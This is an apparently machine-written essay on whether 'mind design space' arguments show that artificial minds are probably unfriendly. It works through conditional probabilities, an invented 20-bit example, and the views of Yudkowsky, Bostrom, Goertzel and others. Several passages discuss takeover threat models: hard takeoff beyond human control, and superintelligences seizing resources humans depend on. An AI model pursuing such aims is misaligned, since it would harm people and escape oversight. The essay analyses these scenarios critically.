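# Which programs count as minds, and what a random mind would be like

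## What the argument says and what it leaves open

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, including human minds, animal minds, and every artificial mind that anyone could build. Writers on artificial intelligence usually picture it as an enormous map of programs or designs, with all of humanity as a single dot. Since at least 2008, some of them have argued that human-like minds fill so little of the map that a mind built from scratch will probably land somewhere else, and that nobody should expect it to want what people want. Critics answer that engineers train minds, largely on human writing, rather than picking them at random, so the size of the rest of the map may have no bearing on the result.

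The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the early 2010s, summarizes the argument. It describes human minds as "a tiny dot in the vast space of all possible mind designs" and adds that very different minds are unlikely to share the complex motives of humans and other mammals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had used the same image in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because we judge them by how much humans differ from each other, and that they are very similar when compared with all logically possible minds.

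Written out as steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The space of possible minds is vast.
2. Minds with human-like motives fill a tiny part of it.
3. An artificial mind will be some member of that space.
4. So an artificial mind will probably lack human-like motives.
5. A capable mind without human-like motives would probably be bad for humans.
6. So a capable artificial mind would probably be bad for humans.

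The opening premises are about how many possible minds there are, while the conclusions are about how likely one of them is. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that the number of designs is enough to support some claims. With an astronomical number of designs, a statement about every possible mind has an astronomical number of chances to be false, and a statement that at least one mind has some property has just as many chances to be true. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what all AIs will do. But the forecast depends on what most minds are like, and then on a step from "most" to "probably".

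MIRI's primer also exempts whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain, from its warning about strange motives. An emulation is a point in the same vast space as other possible minds, but it escapes the warning because people know where it came from. Bostrom makes a similar allowance for minds copied from a human template, though he cautions that copying could corrupt the values, and another for designers competent enough to install the goal they intended. *bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post that expounds his views, repeats the warning about vast space but concedes in brackets that humans will be doing the programming. So even sympathetic presentations let knowledge of a mind's origin outweigh the size of the space. It remains an open question how much anyone knows in this way about an AI produced by training.

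### Four choices and a formula

Anyone who wants a probability out of the picture has to fix four things. One is a space of candidates, the collection of items from which the AI supposedly comes; these could be programs, settings of a neural network, or goals. Another is a criterion of mindhood, written M, which decides which candidates count as minds. There must also be a measure, written μ (the Greek letter mu), which is a rule for how much probability each part of the space receives. Last comes a target property, written U, which here means "unfriendly". The probability that a mind is unfriendly is then

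**P(U given M) = μ(U and M) / μ(M)**

The denominator is the total weight of the candidates that count as minds, and the numerator is the weight of those minds that are unfriendly. This is the ordinary ratio for conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates it with a die, where the probability of rolling a 1, given that the roll is odd, is 1/3. In the notation above, M is the set of odd rolls, which has weight 1/2, and "1 and odd" has weight 1/6, so the ratio is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. The ratio is defined only if μ(M) is greater than zero.

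The formula does not include the size of the space. Adding a billion candidates that fail the criterion does not change the fraction, and adding a billion that pass changes it only if they carry weight and their mix of friendly and unfriendly minds differs from the existing one. A vast space is therefore compatible with any probability of unfriendliness from 0 to 1. To show that this probability is high, a defender of the argument has to show that unfriendly minds hold most of the weight among minds.

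Probability theory does not determine the weights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, its axioms assign 1 to the whole space and 0 to the empty set, but do not specify how to distribute probability initially within the space. Writers on possible minds have used three kinds of measure. A uniform measure gives every item counted the same weight. A simplicity-weighted measure gives more weight to items with shorter descriptions, typically halving the weight for each extra bit. A training-induced measure gives each system the probability that a particular training process would produce it.

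An old justification for the uniform measure is the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities are equally probable when no evidence favours one over another. Laplace had already calculated probabilities this way, dividing the number of favourable cases by the number of all cases, before the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle. Combined with a count, the principle gives what philosophers and AI researchers call a counting argument, which infers that X is likely because more of the possibilities are X. Lottery players are right to reason this way when the lottery is fair, because the organisers ensure that every ticket has the same chance.

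Applying the principle to minds raises three difficulties. First, someone has to choose which units get equal weight, and equal weight per program is a different assumption from equal weight per behaviour or per goal. Bertrand's paradoxes are the classic demonstration that such choices can give contradictory answers. Second, under the standard axioms, no flat distribution exists over an infinite list of separate items, so treating all programs equally requires a cap on their length, such as Yudkowsky's trillion bits. Third, the principle applies only where evidence is missing or evenly balanced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that a complete lack of evidence ever arises outside artificial examples, since people know a good deal even about coins. The developers of an AI system know its data, its training method and how earlier systems turned out. They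 may not know enough to predict its aims, but they have some evidence about them.

### Alien and unfriendly

The plain form of the argument also conflates alien minds, which are unlike humans in thought or motivation, with unfriendly minds, which have aims that would be bad for humans if pursued capably. MIRI defines Friendly AI by its effects, as an AI that is good for humanity rather than bad. A definition based on aims is similar, but it also covers systems too weak to have had much effect yet.

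"Alien" can mean several things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an unusual profile of abilities, goals that diverge from human intentions, and ideas that humans would have been unlikely to reach on their own. It focuses on a fourth possibility, that a language model uses internal distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Only the divergent goals bear directly on friendliness. A model could use categories that nobody can name and still have goals that suit people well.

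A program could also be human-like without being friendly. A faithful emulation of a cruel and ambitious person would be about as human-like as software can get, but it would be unfriendly. Bostrom thinks a creature that evolved on another planet would plausibly have motives to do with food, injury, predators or offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these at all. By that standard, the extraterrestrial is more like us than the machine is, but it would not necessarily be friendlier, since it might want our food and territory.

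So the argument needs a further claim to get from "alien" to "unfriendly". MIRI argues that a superintelligence, whatever its goals, would tend to take resources that help it achieve them, including the energy and elements on which human life depends. If that is right, a great many alien aims become unfriendly once the mind that has them is powerful enough. But this claim needs its own defence, because showing that human minds are a tiny dot in the space of possible minds does not support it.

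### What counts as a mind

The criterion of mindhood tends to get less scrutiny than the measure, perhaps because everyone feels they know a mind when they meet one. There is no agreed definition, as Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, says outright before he offers his own. At least six criteria are in play, some explicit and some only implied by what a writer counts:

- Any program. Yampolskiy identifies minds with programs that would exhibit intelligence if suitably embodied, which is narrower than this, but he also considers counting a universal Turing machine, a bare mechanism that can run any program fed to it. The smallest he cites has 22 instructions. If that is a mind, little software is too humble to qualify.
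- Any strong optimiser, meaning any process that powerfully steers the world towards some outcomes over others. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, passes easily. Yudkowsky remarks that people would arguably not recognise it as a mind.
- Anything that passes a performance test. The AI researcher Shane Legg defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition MIRI adopts. Set a pass mark on such a scale, and a gigantic table of stored responses counts as a mind if it scores well enough.
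- An agent with a separable goal, in which the machinery for planning is one component and the thing it plans for is another. Bostrom's example is an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.
- A trained network. The candidates here are settings of a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes, and the ones that count are those that do well on the training task. A language model that predicts its training text accurately is an example.
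- A human-like character. Pierucci and colleagues describe the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, on which a language model first learns to simulate many personas from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. What one counts is then the Assistant, a character with roughly human psychology, and the network that plays it drops into the background.

Researchers call one rival to the last criterion the Shoggoth view. It holds that the underlying network is itself an agent and merely play-acts the Assistant. The network's own psychology and goals could then be alien or inscrutable. Two people could therefore agree about every sentence a model produces and still disagree about whether they are talking to a human-like mind, because they disagree about which thing is the mind.

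Some authors prefer not to draw a line. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher Aaron Sloman, in 1984, hoped researchers would study similarities and differences between systems instead of dividing the universe into minds and non-minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a cluster of graded features, including stable goals, intelligence, autonomy and a coherent personality. The more of these features a system has, or the greater their degree, the better it qualifies as a digital mind. Even an unintelligent system can count if it has a coherent personality and learns through its interactions with the world. The paper acknowledges that the criteria are vague. One can still use the formula by counting a borderline case at half weight in both the numerator and the denominator, but one would have to justify that weight.

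Yudkowsky complains about people who declare that anything that doesn't think their way is "by definition" not a mind. He is right that a definition cannot make a dangerous program safe. But μ(M) is the denominator of the fraction, so anyone who doesn't say what M is cannot give a probability.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, the candidates are all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. A machine reads each string from the left as a program. If the program needs fewer than 20 bits, the machine ignores the unused tail, so that many strings give the same behaviour.

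Only three sorts of program are capable of anything much:

- One optimiser with a simple goal needs 8 bits. The other 12 are free to vary, so 2¹² = 4,096 strings produce it. It is unfriendly.
- One imitator of humans needs 12 bits, which leaves 8 free, so 2⁸ = 256 strings produce it. It is friendly.
- An optimiser with a complex goal needs 14 bits. There are 64 such goals, each with 2⁶ = 64 strings, or 4,096 strings in all. Exactly one of the 64 goals is friendly.

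That makes 8,448 capable strings and 66 distinct capable behaviours. There are 256 + 64 = 320 friendly strings, which produce 2 distinct friendly behaviours. For each of three criteria, the table shows the share of minds that are friendly, first weighting all strings equally and then all distinct behaviours equally.

| What counts as a mind | Equal weight for each | Friendly | Total | Share friendly |
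|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every program | string | 320 | 1,048,576 | 0.03% |
| Capable programs | string | 320 | 8,448 | 3.8% |
| Capable programs | behaviour | 2 | 66 | 3.0% |
| Capable programs that model people | string | 320 | 512 | 62.5% |
| Capable programs that model people | behaviour | 2 | 5 | 40% |

Only 0.03% of the strings are friendly, but over 99% of the others do nothing of consequence. Only 8,128 strings, or 0.8% of the total, are unfriendly, meaning they have aims that would be bad for humans if pursued capably. So if every program counts as a mind, almost no minds are friendly because almost all of them do nothing of consequence, but it is false that almost all minds are unfriendly.

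Among capable programs, about 96% of the weight is unfriendly by strings and 97% by behaviours, much as the forecast's defenders expect. The last two rows also require a mind to model people, that is, to represent what they believe and want well enough to predict them. If the imitator and four of the complex-goal optimisers, including the friendly one, do this, the total is 256 + (4 × 64) = 512 strings and 5 behaviours. Three of these five programs model people without caring about them, but the share of friendly minds still rises from under 4% to 62.5% by strings.

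A defender of the original argument should object that a competent optimiser with a simple goal would learn to model people as soon as that became useful. The defender may be right. Readmitting that one disputed program cuts the friendly share of strings from well over half to 320 of 4,608, or 6.9%. Counted by behaviours, the friendly share is then 2 of 6, or 33%.

How much the measure matters depends on the criterion. For capable programs, counting strings rather than behaviours makes little difference. For the five programs that model people, the choice determines whether friendly minds are in the majority. The imitator needs two bits fewer than each of the other four, so it has four times as many strings as any one of them. This advantage disappears when each behaviour is counted once. The size of the space does not affect the percentages in the table. Lengthening every string from 20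 bits to 30 multiplies each count of strings, friendly or unfriendly, by 1,024.

Suppose developers train a system, and training always produces one of the five programs that model people. Each program's weight is then the probability that training produces it, so strings and behaviours no longer get equal weight. If training produces the imitator 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, the chance of a friendly result is 90% + 2.5% = 92.5%. If it produces the imitator only 10% of the time and each of the others 22.5%, the chance is 10% + 22.5% = 32.5%, below the 40% we get by weighting the five equally.

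The critics are right that we don't need to know how many of the million strings are friendly if training determines which one we get. But training determines this in both cases, and the odds are better than nine in ten in one and less than one in three in the other. To tell which case is closer to the truth, we need to know how often a given kind of training produces each sort of system.

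## Yudkowsky's trillion-bit space of minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky calls "What will AIs be like?" a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class. Humans form one because they share a brain architecture, but he thinks "AI" is more like a term for everything that isn't a duck. He suggests that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

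He chose the petunia because people and plants both depend on ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. Once many genes depend on a given gene, a mutation in it tends to break something, so evolution conserves it. Separately designed AIs need not share this inheritance. Phil Goetz, commenting under *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought the biochemistry was no evidence for that. He argued that ATP synthase is a building block, like a Lego brick or the word "the", which appears in both English poems and legal documents. His objection is reasonable, since a shared component is weak evidence of overall similarity and Yudkowsky gives no other way to measure the distance between two minds.

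### The map and its outer edge

Each region of Yudkowsky's map lies inside a larger one. Humans are a dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than us but are still people in a sense we would understand. The ellipse lies within a region of posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow into. That region lies within a sphere of minds in general, which also includes possible AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a larger space of optimisation processes.

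The surface of the sphere therefore separates minds from everything else, although Yudkowsky never states the rule for what counts as a mind. He places natural selection outside, even though it designs complex artefacts and selects among complex strategies. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, arguably belongs outside too. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky calls it "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power because it can't recognise itself in a mirror.

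Shane Legg asked Yudkowsky in the comments whether anyone had proved this. Yudkowsky pointed to an old mailing-list discussion of AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with fixed limits on computing time and program length. Legg replied that AIXI-tl could probably be broken but that he was unsure about AIXI itself. He said he would treat the remark as an opinion until he saw a proof. One commenter suggested putting a webcam and a mirror in front of AIXI and rewarding it only when it printed "I recognize myself", which it would eventually learn to do. Another asked what would happen if AIXI destroyed its own brain first. A third asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind, given that human brains qualify, evolution doesn't, and AIXI may or may not, and proposed dropping the word.

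Whether AIXI-like optimisers count as minds affects which generalisations about minds are true. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the claim that agents of any intelligence could pursue any kind of goal, describes AIXI-tl as able to care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. If AIXI-tl is a mind, then not every mind could be given goals about the outside world and, if Yudkowsky is right about the mirror, not every powerful mind has a concept of itself. AIXI itself is harder to classify. Its formula fits on one line but no computer can run it, so whether it falls within a trillion-bit limit depends on whether "specified" means written down or running.

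Which programs count as minds also affects the probabilities. In the invented 20-bit example above, excluding the optimiser with a simple goal reduces the capable strings from 8,448 to 4,352 and raises the friendly share from 3.8% to 7.4%. But changing the definition makes nobody safer, and a better reason to exclude such agents would be that they can't do much. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI paper, argues that an agent that doesn't model itself may hijack its own reward signal, and may never become superintelligent, because it can't protect or improve its own hardware. This claim about the agent's behaviour could turn out to be wrong.

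Yudkowsky doesn't count AIXI as a mind, but he keeps it on his larger map of optimisers, where people can still worry about it. The people he criticises say that whatever thinks differently is "by definition" not a mind, and they do so to protect a generalisation about minds. Arbital makes a similar objection to "thick" definitions of intelligence, which require an agent's aims to be reasonable. If an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, refusing to call it intelligent does not reduce its power.

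### Two to the trillionth power

To get a number, Yudkowsky considers only minds whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) or less. Each bit has two possible values, so there are 2 to the trillionth power strings of exactly a trillion bits. That number has about 301 billion digits, and including shorter strings nearly doubles it. Yudkowsky uses 2 to the trillionth power as the number of chances for a claim about all these minds to be false, and for a claim that at least one of them has some property to be true.

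Yudkowsky's number counts strings, and most strings may not describe a mind. Suppose that a string describes a mind only if 100 billion of its bits take particular values. Then only one string in 2 to the power of 100 billion qualifies, but that still leaves 2 to the power of 900 billion strings. There is still plenty of variety, but Yudkowsky can't treat the number of strings as the number of minds. Duplicates also inflate the number, as they did in the 20-bit example. A program that needs only a billion bits appears 2 to the power of 999 billion times among the trillion-bit strings.

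Talk of "chances" is also misleading because programs don't acquire their properties through independent draws. What a program does follows from its code and its inputs, and a single mathematical fact can settle a question for all programs. If each of n minds did have an independent probability p of breaking a rule, the probability that all of them kept it would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million and ten million minds, that would be about 1 in 22,000. With Yudkowsky's number of minds, it would be practically zero.

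A commenter under *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* gave a good example of a generalisation that holds for every trillion-bit mind. None of them can predict, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually halt. Alan Turing proved that nothing a computer can run is able to do this, so the generalisation is true despite having 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false. For the same reason, the claim that at least one of these minds can solve the halting problem is false, despite having just as many chances to be true. It is also trivially true that every mind in the collection can be specified in a trillion bits, because Yudkowsky defined the collection that way.

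The commenter admitted that the halting result applies to everything, minds or not, so we learn little about minds from it. The commenter proposed instead that every mind has some input that changes its state, which is untrue of rocks. Whether this is true depends on the criterion for counting as a mind. If passing a performance test is enough, the gigantic table of stored responses is a counterexample, because it can pass the test but stays the same however often anyone consults it.

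Yudkowsky says that somewhere in the space there is a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property", which rules out solving the halting problem, since no program can do that. We have to examine a property to find out whether it is compatible with being a mind, or with being a capable one, and counting strings doesn't help. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky ignored convergence, since all optimisers have to approximate something like Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent updates its beliefs on evidence and takes the action with the best expected result. If that is right, a great many capable minds resemble each other in this respect, however many there are. The same commenter expected convergence on altruism as well, partly because repeated dealings among social animals reward cooperation. That claim is much weaker, since an AI need not have been a social animal.

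Yudkowsky's main advice doesn't depend on the number of possible minds, because one exception refutes a claim about all minds. He thinks people make such claims because they imagine themselves in the mind's place and report what they would do, or because they imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and hands it back if the instructions seem pointless. He would rather people worked out what a mind does from the way it is made, which is good advice even if there are only a dozen possible minds.

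None of this gives a probability. If exactly one of the trillion-bit minds breaks a rule, the rule is false as a universal claim, but a mind picked uniformly from the collection will almost certainly obey it. A kind of mind could also be extremely rare in the space and still be the kind that people build, because they aim for it. Arbital's entry on the width of mind design space allows that most designs may share some property, and suggests that if we dislike the property, we may be able to find a special design without it. That entry uses a billion binary design choices, and the one on orthogonality uses a million bits. The exponent has varied by a factor of a million without affecting the argument, as we should expect if the argument only needs a lot of minds.

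### Goertzel and the random mind

A random draw from the space of minds does appear explicitly in an essay by a critic, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He was an adviser to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and had held the title of director of research there. He wrote the essay in October 2010 as a reply to people influenced by the institute, who had filled his blog's comments with pleas for his own AI project to fail. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) defines the "Scary Idea" as the view that working towards advanced general AI without a provably non-dangerous design is highly likely to end the human race.

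Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for this written down, so he assembled one from things he had heard and read, stressing that the wording was his own. It has four parts:

1. A mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
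3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly improves itself beyond human control, is fairly likely.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will probably produce a system that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

He objects least to the random-mind premise. He calls it "reasonably plausible, though I'm not by any means convinced", because nobody yet understands how breadth of intelligence relates to depth of empathy. He disagrees much more with the other three. He thinks human value is fairly robust, since it has changed a good deal over time and taken many forms. He thinks a hard takeoff is possible, but very unlikely before some system has obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human.

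Goertzel says he has no strong sense of the odds for AIs that people design. Whether an apparently friendly AI stays friendly through a takeoff probably depends on many features of the system, and he expects researchers to identify them by experimenting with early versions, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers. He also thinks people would convey human values better by interacting with an AI than by writing those values as a formal goal. He can therefore grant that most random minds would be unfriendly without forecasting what his own project would produce. He complains that showing that something scary is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

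The replies on the discussion site LessWrong mostly concerned the premise he had half accepted. In the thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one participant approvingly reposted a comment calling it an "obvious truth" that mind design space contains every combination of intelligence and empathy. Another disagreed, arguing that beyond a certain level, an intelligence without empathy would forgo the enormous gains of long-term cooperation with humans, and so would be less intelligent than it could be. Others answered that a sufficiently advanced AI could do everything humans can, and might gain more by turning their atoms into something useful than by trading with them. Their argument is stronger, because the gains from cooperation depend on what the other party has to offer, and a person would gain very little from cooperating with *E. coli*.

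A short comment further down the thread is more relevant to the probability. The commenter agreed that the space contains all those combinations, but added that some of the weird ones get much less weight. This accepts the existence claim in full and moves the disagreement to the measure, which is how much weight each kind of mind gets. Goertzel's opponents would then have had to argue that minds without empathy carry most of the weight.

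Another reply in *Ben Goertzel* corrected his account of fragile values. The commenter said the main problem is that roughly human values are hard to implement in the first place, and that most AI programmers underestimate how complex those values are and reach for "hacky" solutions. This worry is about designed minds, so it doesn't depend on drawing a mind at random. The programmers aim at a small target with poor tools and miss. How often and how badly they would miss depends on the tools and on what surrounds the target.

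### From possible to probable

Yudkowsky wrote about randomness a few years later, in a 2013 post for MIRI, *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, which Gyges quotes in *Counting Arguments and AI*. The post's statement of the orthogonality thesis begins with an existence claim, that mind design space is huge enough to contain agents with almost any set of preferences. In a separate passage, Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. He expects that it would do nothing with the galaxy that humans would value, because a preference for a diverse civilisation of beings who lead interesting lives is unlikely to arise by chance.

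What counts as "unlikely" depends on a probability distribution. Arbital's *Random utility function* proposes drawing the utility function as a random computer program, with shorter programs more probable. It concludes that the result would very probably be the moral equivalent of a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It bases this conclusion on a separate thesis about the complexity of human value, rather than on the size of mind design space. It also warns that a random utility function is not the utility function of an agent picked at random from those that actually exist. So even if the conclusion is correct, it applies to the AIs people build only if those AIs' goals resemble draws from that distribution.

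The section "Size of mind design space" in Arbital's orthogonality entry argues that the number of possible minds undermines the intuition that AIs are a particular kind of alien who "will" want particular things. It makes no claim about probability. The entry calls the argument exceptionally generic, since the same reasoning would apply to any property of a mind, and describes it as useful mainly for getting people out of the habit of picturing AI as a strange foreign tribe. The argument comes first in the entry's list of arguments for orthogonality, which runs roughly from the oldest and weakest to the newest and strongest.

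Gyges thinks such caution is a retreat. According to Gyges, Yudkowsky and many of his readers hold that AI will almost certainly kill everyone because the space of minds is so large, but when challenged they fall back on the uncontroversial claim that a dangerous AI could exist. Philosophers call this a motte and bailey. Gyges's best evidence is from the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges thinks "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only as a comparison of the sizes of two spaces. Gyges finds a better argument in a 2022 list of dangers, where Yudkowsky mentions "unbounded degrees of freedom" in goals, but considers it a counting argument too.

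Gyges draws a comparison with creationists, who calculate that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. They leave out selection, which accumulates small improvements, and ignore how much working proteins resemble each other. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so it is fairly easy to get one from the other, however many useless proteins there are. Gyges argues that the true equivalent of a random draw in AI is a large untrained neural network, which produces nothing or noise. Developers start from human data and earlier systems, so almost all the minds on Yudkowsky's map have a negligible chance of ever existing.

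This refutes any forecast that rests on the size of the space alone, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Selection explains how evolution finds proteins that work, because organisms whose proteins fail leave fewer descendants. It likewise explains how training can find systems that perform well. It explains how training could find friendly ones only if friendliness, or something that comes with it, improves the score. Gyges concedes part of this, saying that incautious developers could bring about doom, and that human influence on a training target doesn't show how hard it is to optimise for good values.

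Gyges also uses AIXI to argue against Yudkowsky. AIXI gives a hypothesis of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple hypotheses get most of the weight and the size of the space hardly matters. But those hypotheses are about the agent's environment, and weighting minds the same way is a further step. Arbital's entry on random utility functions weights goals this way and still ends up with paperclips. Yudkowsky also brought up AIXI as something that might not be a mind, not to show how alien minds can be, as Gyges claims.

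The quotations are weaker evidence of a motte and bailey than Gyges suggests. The quoted 2013 remark about random utility functions is conditional, and it doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals. The line from the book does make a forecast about real AIs, but its authors could believe it for reasons to do with training, good or bad. Gyges says that if the counting argument isn't why they expect catastrophe, they have no real idea why they do. That is a strong claim about people who have also argued at length that values are hard to specify. Gyges shows that the size of the space of minds could not justify the forecast, but not that size is their only reason for it.

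Some texts openly adopt the modest reading. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, treats it as a claim about "possible states", namely that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity. Arbital draws only two practical lessons from orthogonality, that a nice AI can be built and that if the builders fail, the AI won't automatically decide to be nice. Neither lesson includes an estimate of how often builders fail. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the motives of superintelligences could turn out to be strongly correlated, as human motives are, even if no proof or physical law ties motivation to intelligence.

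On this reading, the map removes a false presumption that minds are human-like, and that can legitimately change someone's probabilities. Suppose a person is 95% sure that any intelligent machine would value fairness, because every intelligent being they have met does. All of those beings were human, with the same brain architecture and evolutionary history, so they are poor evidence about other kinds of minds. Once the person sees this, they no longer have good reason to be 95% sure. But the map doesn't give them a new probability, and it doesn't show that the probability is close to zero.

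## Yampolskiy's numbered list of all minds

Yudkowsky kept his collection of minds finite by capping their length at a trillion bits. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy drops the cap and describes a way to list every possible mind.

He begins with materialism. If it is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. Such simulations belong to the same class as any other artificial agent, so he identifies minds with programs. Any program is a string of binary digits, and any such string also represents a whole number, so every mind has a number. The program must run for any thinking to happen, so he assumes that a universal Turing machine is available to run it, in a physical or simulated body. Many numbers encode nothing intelligent. Those that encode minds are at most countably infinite, so someone could label them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out.

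To show that the list never ends, Yampolskiy supposes that some mind M has a favourite number N. Changing that number to N + 1 in a copy of M makes a new mind, provided that one different fact is enough to make a mind different, and this step can be repeated forever. Another construction keeps the mind's knowledge the same but adds a pause of one nanosecond after every computational step in the first copy, two nanoseconds in the second, and so on. Some copies would take longer than the age of the universe to produce a one-word greeting, but all of them can solve the same problems.

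The listing procedure takes a whole number (Yampolskiy's example is 42), tests whether it encodes a mind, keeps or discards it, and moves on to the next. The test is difficult because Rice's theorem rules out a fully general method for deciding such things about programs. Yampolskiy suggests an arbitrary time limit on the test. But if the test runs the program and watches for signs of intelligence, a copy with long enough pauses will show none before time runs out, and the procedure will discard it. Only finitely many of the delayed copies survive, so the time limit breaks one of the two proofs that the list is infinite. The favourite-number copies can still pass, since a mind can show intelligence without reciting its favourite number.

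### Telling minds apart

Yampolskiy's list is in numerical order, so it has a smallest member, which he supposes might be the 22-instruction universal Turing machine. That fits poorly with his own definition of a mind as an intelligence that has knowledge of its environment. The machine could run a simulated person if someone put the program on its tape, but with a blank tape it knows nothing about its environment and doesn't learn.

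Yampolskiy quite consistently applies the rule that a difference of one fact makes a different mind. By this rule, identical twins have different minds, a cloned mind differs from the original as soon as the two have different experiences, and the same person may count as another mind when drunk or starving. He also says that learning something new could turn you into a different mind, so a person presumably becomes many different minds in a single morning.

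By the same rule, there are infinitely many human-like minds. A simulation of one accountant, given enough memory, could have any number as its favourite, so simulations of that accountant alone would supply infinitely many. Yampolskiy calls human minds a small subset of constant size and puts the number that have ever existed at about 100 billion, but this compares the people who have existed with all the minds that could exist.

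Other rules for telling minds apart give different counts. If two programs are the same mind whenever they give the same answers to the same inputs, the delayed copies count as one mind, unless timing is part of the answer. The favourite-number copies remain distinct, because they give different answers when asked for their favourite number. If we distinguish minds only by how they would treat people, the favourite-number copies also count as one mind.

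Computer scientists have the same difficulty with much simpler objects. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) discuss Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and takes remainders, while another subtracts repeatedly, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. On a Turing machine that represents numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise rule captures the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm". A 2025 paper with the same title argues that comparing only inputs and outputs is too coarse, because it makes an efficient method identical to a brute-force search that finds the same answer. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the matter "really a subjective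 decision". Without an agreed way to count algorithms, people are unlikely to agree on how to count possible minds.

### No fair draw from an endless list

Suppose we accept the one-fact rule anyway and try to draw a mind from the list, giving each mind the same probability p. The probabilities have to add up to 1.

1. Suppose p is greater than zero, say one in a million. Then a million and one minds already have a total probability above 1. A smaller p only means that it takes more minds to go over, and the list never runs out. So p can't be greater than zero.
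2. Suppose p is zero. Then the total is zero plus zero plus zero, without end, which is zero and not 1.
3. No other value is available, so no uniform probability exists on the list.

The second step uses countable additivity, a rule that lets us add up the probabilities of an infinite list of separate outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* describes how the mathematician Bruno de Finetti avoided the contradiction by allowing only finite sums. Each mind can then have probability 0 while the whole list has probability 1.

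This has a drawback, because betting arguments like those for the other rules of probability seem to require countable additivity too. Paul Bartha's *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery* (2004) acknowledges this and proposes a way to reconcile the two. Someone who gives every mind zero chance should be willing to give away tickets, one per mind, each paying £1 if the draw picks that mind. Exactly one ticket will win, so this person is certain to lose £1.

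De Finetti's solution doesn't supply the forecast either. It gives probability zero to any finite group of minds, but there may be infinitely many friendly minds and infinitely many unfriendly ones, and the zeros don't determine how to divide the total probability between them. We might also require that relabelling the minds never changes a probability, as in a raffle, where it doesn't matter which ticket has which number. Suppose we split the friendly minds into two infinite groups, A and B, and call the unfriendly minds C. Relabelling can exchange A with C, or B with C, so all three must be equally likely, and an unfriendly mind has probability 1/3. But relabelling can also exchange all the friendly minds with C, which makes the probability 1/2. The requirement therefore contradicts itself even if we add only finitely many probabilities.

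### Reordering the list

Another approach is to go down the list and track what share of the minds so far are friendly. The favourite-number method can turn one friendly mind and one unfriendly mind into infinitely many variants of each, assuming that a favourite number doesn't affect friendliness. The table shows three ways to interleave them.

| Pattern, repeated forever | Friendly among the first 1,000 | Share approaches |
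|---|---:|---:|
| 1 friendly, 1 unfriendly | 500 | 1/2 |
| 1 friendly, 99 unfriendly | 10 | 1/100 |
| 99 friendly, 1 unfriendly | 990 | 99/100 |

All three lists contain the same minds, each exactly once. The fiftieth friendly variant is in position 99 on the first list and position 4,901 on the second. We can also order the minds so that the friendly share never settles. If we list 1 friendly mind, then 10 unfriendly, 100 friendly, 1,000 unfriendly and so on, the friendly share keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%.

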